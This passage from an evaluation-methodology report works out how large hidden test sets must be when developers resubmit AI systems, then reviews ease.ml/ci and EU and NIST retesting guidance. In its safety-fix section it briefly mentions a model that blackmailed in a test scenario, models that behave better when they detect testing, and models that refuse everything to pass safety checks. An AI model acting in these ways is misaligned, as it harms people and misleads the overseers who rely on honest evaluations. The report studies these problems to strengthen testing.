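The required size follows from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, which also gave the worst-case limits on inflation. For scores accurate to within two points with 95% confidence,

n = ln(40N) / (2 × 0.02²)

where N is the number of different systems that the company could end up submitting to that set. For a single system, N is 1 and n is about 4,600.

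For 100 rounds, N is the number of versions the company could submit, counted across every possible series of results. If the company hears only "fail" until its first pass, and the holder then retires the set, the only possible series before each round is all failures. That allows one version per round, so N is 100 and the set needs about 10,400 questions. The company learns something from each failure, but it could have planned its response before testing began.

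If the holder instead reports pass or fail in every round and keeps using the same set, the list of versions roughly doubles each round, as it did for Feng and colleagues' medical software. After 100 rounds the list contains just under 2¹⁰⁰ versions, so the set needs about 91,000 questions.

A compromise is to retire the question set after its fifth pass. The list of possible versions then has about 79 million entries, and the set needs about 27,300 questions.

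Using a new question set for every round avoids adaptation altogether, but 100 rounds would take about 1.04 million questions. Each set needs about 10,400 questions to keep its own chance of error to 0.05%, so that the chance of any error in the 100 rounds stays below 5%.

| Arrangement for up to 100 rounds | Possible systems per set | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| Only "fail" until the first pass, then retire the set | 100 | 10,400 |
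| Pass or fail, retire the set after the fifth pass | 79 million | 27,300 |
| Pass or fail throughout | About 10³⁰ | 91,000 |
| A new set each round | 1 | 1.04 million |
| Exact scores throughout | About 10⁶¹⁹ | 1.8 million |

By this calculation, reporting exact scores from one set takes more questions than replacing the set every time. These sizes are sufficient, but a better mechanism or a developer who exploits the feedback less would need fewer questions. The order of the first four rows is still a good guide to which kinds of feedback require more questions.

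The arrangement that needs the fewest questions guarantees accurate scores, but the set may not last long. If the third version passes, the holder then has to find another 10,400 questions. A company that expects nine or more passes a year would do better with one set of 91,000.

Reporting results for separate topics also requires more questions, which fits Allouah and Duchi's finding about tests with several criteria. Suppose the tax system has to meet five criteria, and the holder scores every question on all five. The test needs about 12,400 questions if the holder reports only a single combined verdict and retires the test the first time the system passes. Reporting pass or fail on each criterion throughout allows 32 possible results per round and raises the number to about 436,000.

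### ease.ml/ci

The idea of matching the size of a test to the feedback it gives comes from *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019). In continuous integration, a common software engineering practice, every change to a program triggers automatic tests. Unlike ordinary software tests, a statistical test set becomes less reliable if developers respond to its results. ease.ml/ci therefore calculates how many labelled examples a team needs, counts how often the team has used them, and alerts the team when it needs a new set. The team can then give the old set to the developers.

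Users choose among three kinds of feedback. In the first, developers see each pass or fail result immediately. In the second, the results go to someone else and developers see nothing. In the third, the test set expires at the first pass, as in the proposal above. Renggli and colleagues use a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, which would lower the three main figures for the tax company from 4,600 to about 3,700, from 10,400 to about 9,500, and from 91,000 to about 90,400.

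Their examples mostly assume 32 rounds, about one a day for a month, and a 99.99% chance that every verdict is right. With full pass-or-fail feedback, accuracy to within five points takes 6,279 labels, and accuracy to within one point takes about 157,000, which they consider impractical. They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable, because two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label.

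Comparing each new version with the previous one reduces the number of labels needed. If the two versions disagree on at most 10% of the examples, the difference between their scores varies much less than either score could. For 32 rounds with full feedback and one-point accuracy, this reduces the number of labels from 642,000 to 67,000. The same method would let the tax company detect a two-point improvement over 100 "fail"-only rounds with about 4,800 questions instead of 41,500. Questions on which both versions give the same answer don't need labels, because they don't affect the difference.

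This comparison shows whether the new version is better than the old one, but not whether it is good enough. A customer who needs 80% accuracy still needs the larger test.

Renggli and colleagues tried the system on eight successive models from a 2019 competition to recognise emotions in messages. The basic formula required about 44,000 labelled messages. With their methods for reducing that number, the 5,509 available were enough to measure to within two percentage points if developers got no feedback from the test, or 2.2 points if they did. Under all three conditions they tried, the system kept the seventh model and rejected the eighth, in line with the models' test accuracy. The verdicts were therefore sensible, but the trial doesn't show that the system prevents overfitting, because the developers had built all eight models without seeing any results from this test.

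The proposal is stricter than ease.ml/ci in two ways. The third rule requires an outside party to hold the test, whereas Renggli and colleagues allow the team that builds the models to hold it. The proposal also retires a test set on a fixed date, partly because ease.ml/ci can't detect when the data have changed.

### Measuring how much of a gain carries over

When the holder retires the final set, the company can find out how misleading its development scores had become. It runs an early version and the latest version of the system on both the development questions and the final set. The development questions are the reused test, while the final set is nearly fresh because the company has learned only "pass" or "fail" from it. Suppose the results are as follows.

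| | Reused test | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 60% | 58% |
| Latest version | 75% | 66% |
| Gain | 15 points | 8 points |

Seven of the 15 points did not carry over to the fresh test. The latest version's scores alone would suggest nine points of inflation, but the early version also scored two points lower on the fresh questions, perhaps because they were harder. Subtracting the gain on the fresh test from the gain on the original test removes that difference.

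The subtraction is accurate only if harder questions lower both versions' scores by the same number of points, and in the image replications they usually lowered weaker systems' scores more. This makes little difference in this example, because the formula Recht and colleagues used for harder pictures predicts that a version scoring 75% on the reused test would score 73.3% on the fresh one, making the shortfall 7.3 points instead of seven. Running a few outside systems of similar ability on both tests would be a better check.

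The result also has a margin of error. Suppose each test has 500 questions, and the latest version changes the mark on 25% of the reused questions and 20% of the fresh ones. The standard error of the seven points is then about 2.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 13 points. With 2,000 questions in each test, the interval runs from about 4 to 10 points.

The seven points include the effect of any contamination that occurred between the two versions, which the log may help to identify. They exclude inflation that the early version already had, so the company should use the earliest version it has saved.

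### Retesting after a safety fix

A safety fix should be tested on three groups of cases: the failures that prompted it, new cases of the same kind, and a broad, fresh sample that includes other kinds of situations. The table shows the expected results for three fixes of increasing depth.

| Fix | Old failures | New cases of the same kind | Broad fresh sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter that recognises the exact prompts | Pass | Still fail | No real change |
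| Training on similar scenarios | Pass | Mostly pass | Little change |
| A repair of the underlying cause | Pass | Mostly pass | Fewer failures |

The second row roughly matches what Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained a model on scenarios like their blackmail test. Only a separate audit showed how narrow the improvement was.

Testers should report the three groups separately. If they combined 20 old failures, 200 new cases and 800 broad ones into one score, a complete failure on the old cases would lower it by only two points. The broad sample should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

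Checking that failures are rare takes fewer prompts than measuring a score accurately. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves on less than 1% of prompts, testers need 299 random prompts without a single failure. If the developer may try up to 100 versions and hears only "fail" until one passes, the number rises to 757. This standard also rejects good models. A model that misbehaves on only one prompt in 1,000 has a 47% chance of passing all 757, so a practical test would use more prompts and allow a few failures.

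These numbers are based on the assumption that the prompts are a random sample of what the model will face. When safeguards are being tested, that assumption fails because attackers choose their prompts, so the holder also needs a team to look for new attacks on each version, with the same skills and time in every round. Increasing the sample size also doesn't correct for a model behaving better because it detects that it is being tested.

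### Costs and weak points

The obvious objection is that this requires too many questions. If an expert needs half an hour to write and check each one, 10,400 questions take 5,200 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Hoeffding's inequality covers every possible score, but for scores near 80%, companies can use the usual bell-curve approximation, which requires about 4,800 questions for the same 100 rounds. Alternatively, accepting accuracy to within five points reduces the original 10,400 to about 1,700.

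Some fields don't have that many good questions. With 500, the number in SWE-bench Verified, the formula guarantees accuracy to within 6.1 points for a single system and 9.1 points over 100 "fail"-only rounds. With 50 expert problems, the margin is 19 points before anyone reuses them. Allowing fewer rounds helps very little, because the margin is wide mainly due to the small number of questions. A holder with so few questions should publish the wide margin and rely more on direct comparisons between versions. The FDA's advice to draw each test at random from a growing collection also makes sense, with a log of how often each question has appeared.

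A leak would invalidate the whole calculation, since the list of possible systems depends on the company learning about the final set only through verdicts. A small leak has a limited effect on the score. If a system has memorised the answers to 5% of the questions and gets 80% of the others right, the leak adds one percentage point. But the holder may not know how much has leaked, especially if the questions pass through the company's own servers. The safest arrangement is to run the system on the holder's computers. Where that is impossible, the holder can withhold some questions until the set is retired, then check whether the system does worse on them.

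Developers may object that "fail" doesn't tell them what to fix. For ordinary performance this is a modest drawback, because the development questions still provide full detail, and Bertran and colleagues' agents did at least as well when they learned only whether each model was a new best. But if the development questions don't resemble the final ones, the company could fail for months without knowing why.

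Safety failures need a different rule. If the final set reveals that a model gives usable instructions for a weapon, the holder should tell the company at once. Those questions are then no longer hidden, so the holder moves them to the development set and replaces them. This uses up questions faster, and a company could in principle learn about the set by provoking failures, but leaving a dangerous fault in place would be worse.

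Threats also change while the questions stay the same. Gray Swan's stronger attacker showed that an old set of attacks can be badly out of date even if nobody has overfitted to it. In a March 2026 report on monitoring AI after release, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) lists drift and unforeseen outputs among the reasons to keep measuring. A fixed retirement date for each set helps, but a newer set may also be harder. The holder should therefore run the previous version of the system on the new set too, or the company can't tell whether its system has become worse or the attacks have become better.

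The proposal also needs an organisation to hold the questions and someone to fund it. An organisation that depends on the company's fees has a reason to be lenient. The published record of all rounds makes leniency easier to spot but doesn't remove the incentive.

### What current guidance requires

The European Union's code of practice has the most detailed rules on retesting general-purpose AI. Companies can choose to follow it to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers the most advanced models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter far ahead of current industry practice.

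Under the code, companies run lighter tests at "trigger points" during development, such as a set amount of training or a wider release. They carry out a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and repeat it when they have good reason to think their original case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because of further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. They also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

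If a company finds the risk unacceptable, it has to add protections and go through another round of assessment. Reusing a fixed test in that round can give misleading results, but the code doesn't require new questions or limit the number of rounds. It also lets companies keep any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Its suggestions for sound testing include using large samples and keeping test data out of training, which address sampling error and contamination but not adaptation to earlier results.

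The code does more to support the proposal's first and last rules. It requires companies to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, compare scores across versions, and keep detailed evaluation records for at least ten years after release. A regulator could use those records to count the rounds, although the word "relevant" gives companies some room to omit failed attempts from their reports.

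Outside evaluators must generally take part in the full assessment, unless the company can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed. Companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' test material without permission, which helps keep the questions hidden. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1.

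The exemption for models that are no riskier requires, among other conditions, that the new model score no higher than the older one on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. A company could meet this condition by luck if it tried several harnesses and reported the lowest score. Other conditions make this harder, including a safety margin for measurement error and no known differences that would materially increase the risk. Fixing the harness in advance would be a simpler safeguard.

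Guidance for outside evaluators concentrates on record-keeping. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The report advises evaluators who adjust a test between runs to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. It also warns that elicitation, the search for a model's best performance, can overfit and overestimate the model's ability. This closely matches the proposal's first rule. But the guidance mainly covers automated capability tests and leaves out tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to misbehave, the tests companies most often repeat after a fix.

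NIST's own guidance is voluntary. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The international group built on that draft. In July, NIST launched a testing service that comes closer to the third rule. In its road map for the service, NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party that runs companies' models on hidden data and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The first tasks involve quantum devices, genetic data and video. Hidden data protect against contamination, but companies can still adjust their models in response to their scores, and the road map sets no limit on resubmissions. NIST's *FAQs* also warn users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks.

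The White House also has a voluntary testing framework, but outsiders cannot compare its rules on retesting with the others. The government announced in August that the framework was final but did not release the text or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

In comments to NIST, Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts open AI models, argued that organisations need protocols for when and how often to re-evaluate their systems. It also asked for attention to contamination and to whether a repeated test gives consistent results. A timetable alone would not prevent adaptive overfitting. A company that retests every month on the same questions and sees its exact score each time could follow the timetable while its results become less reliable.
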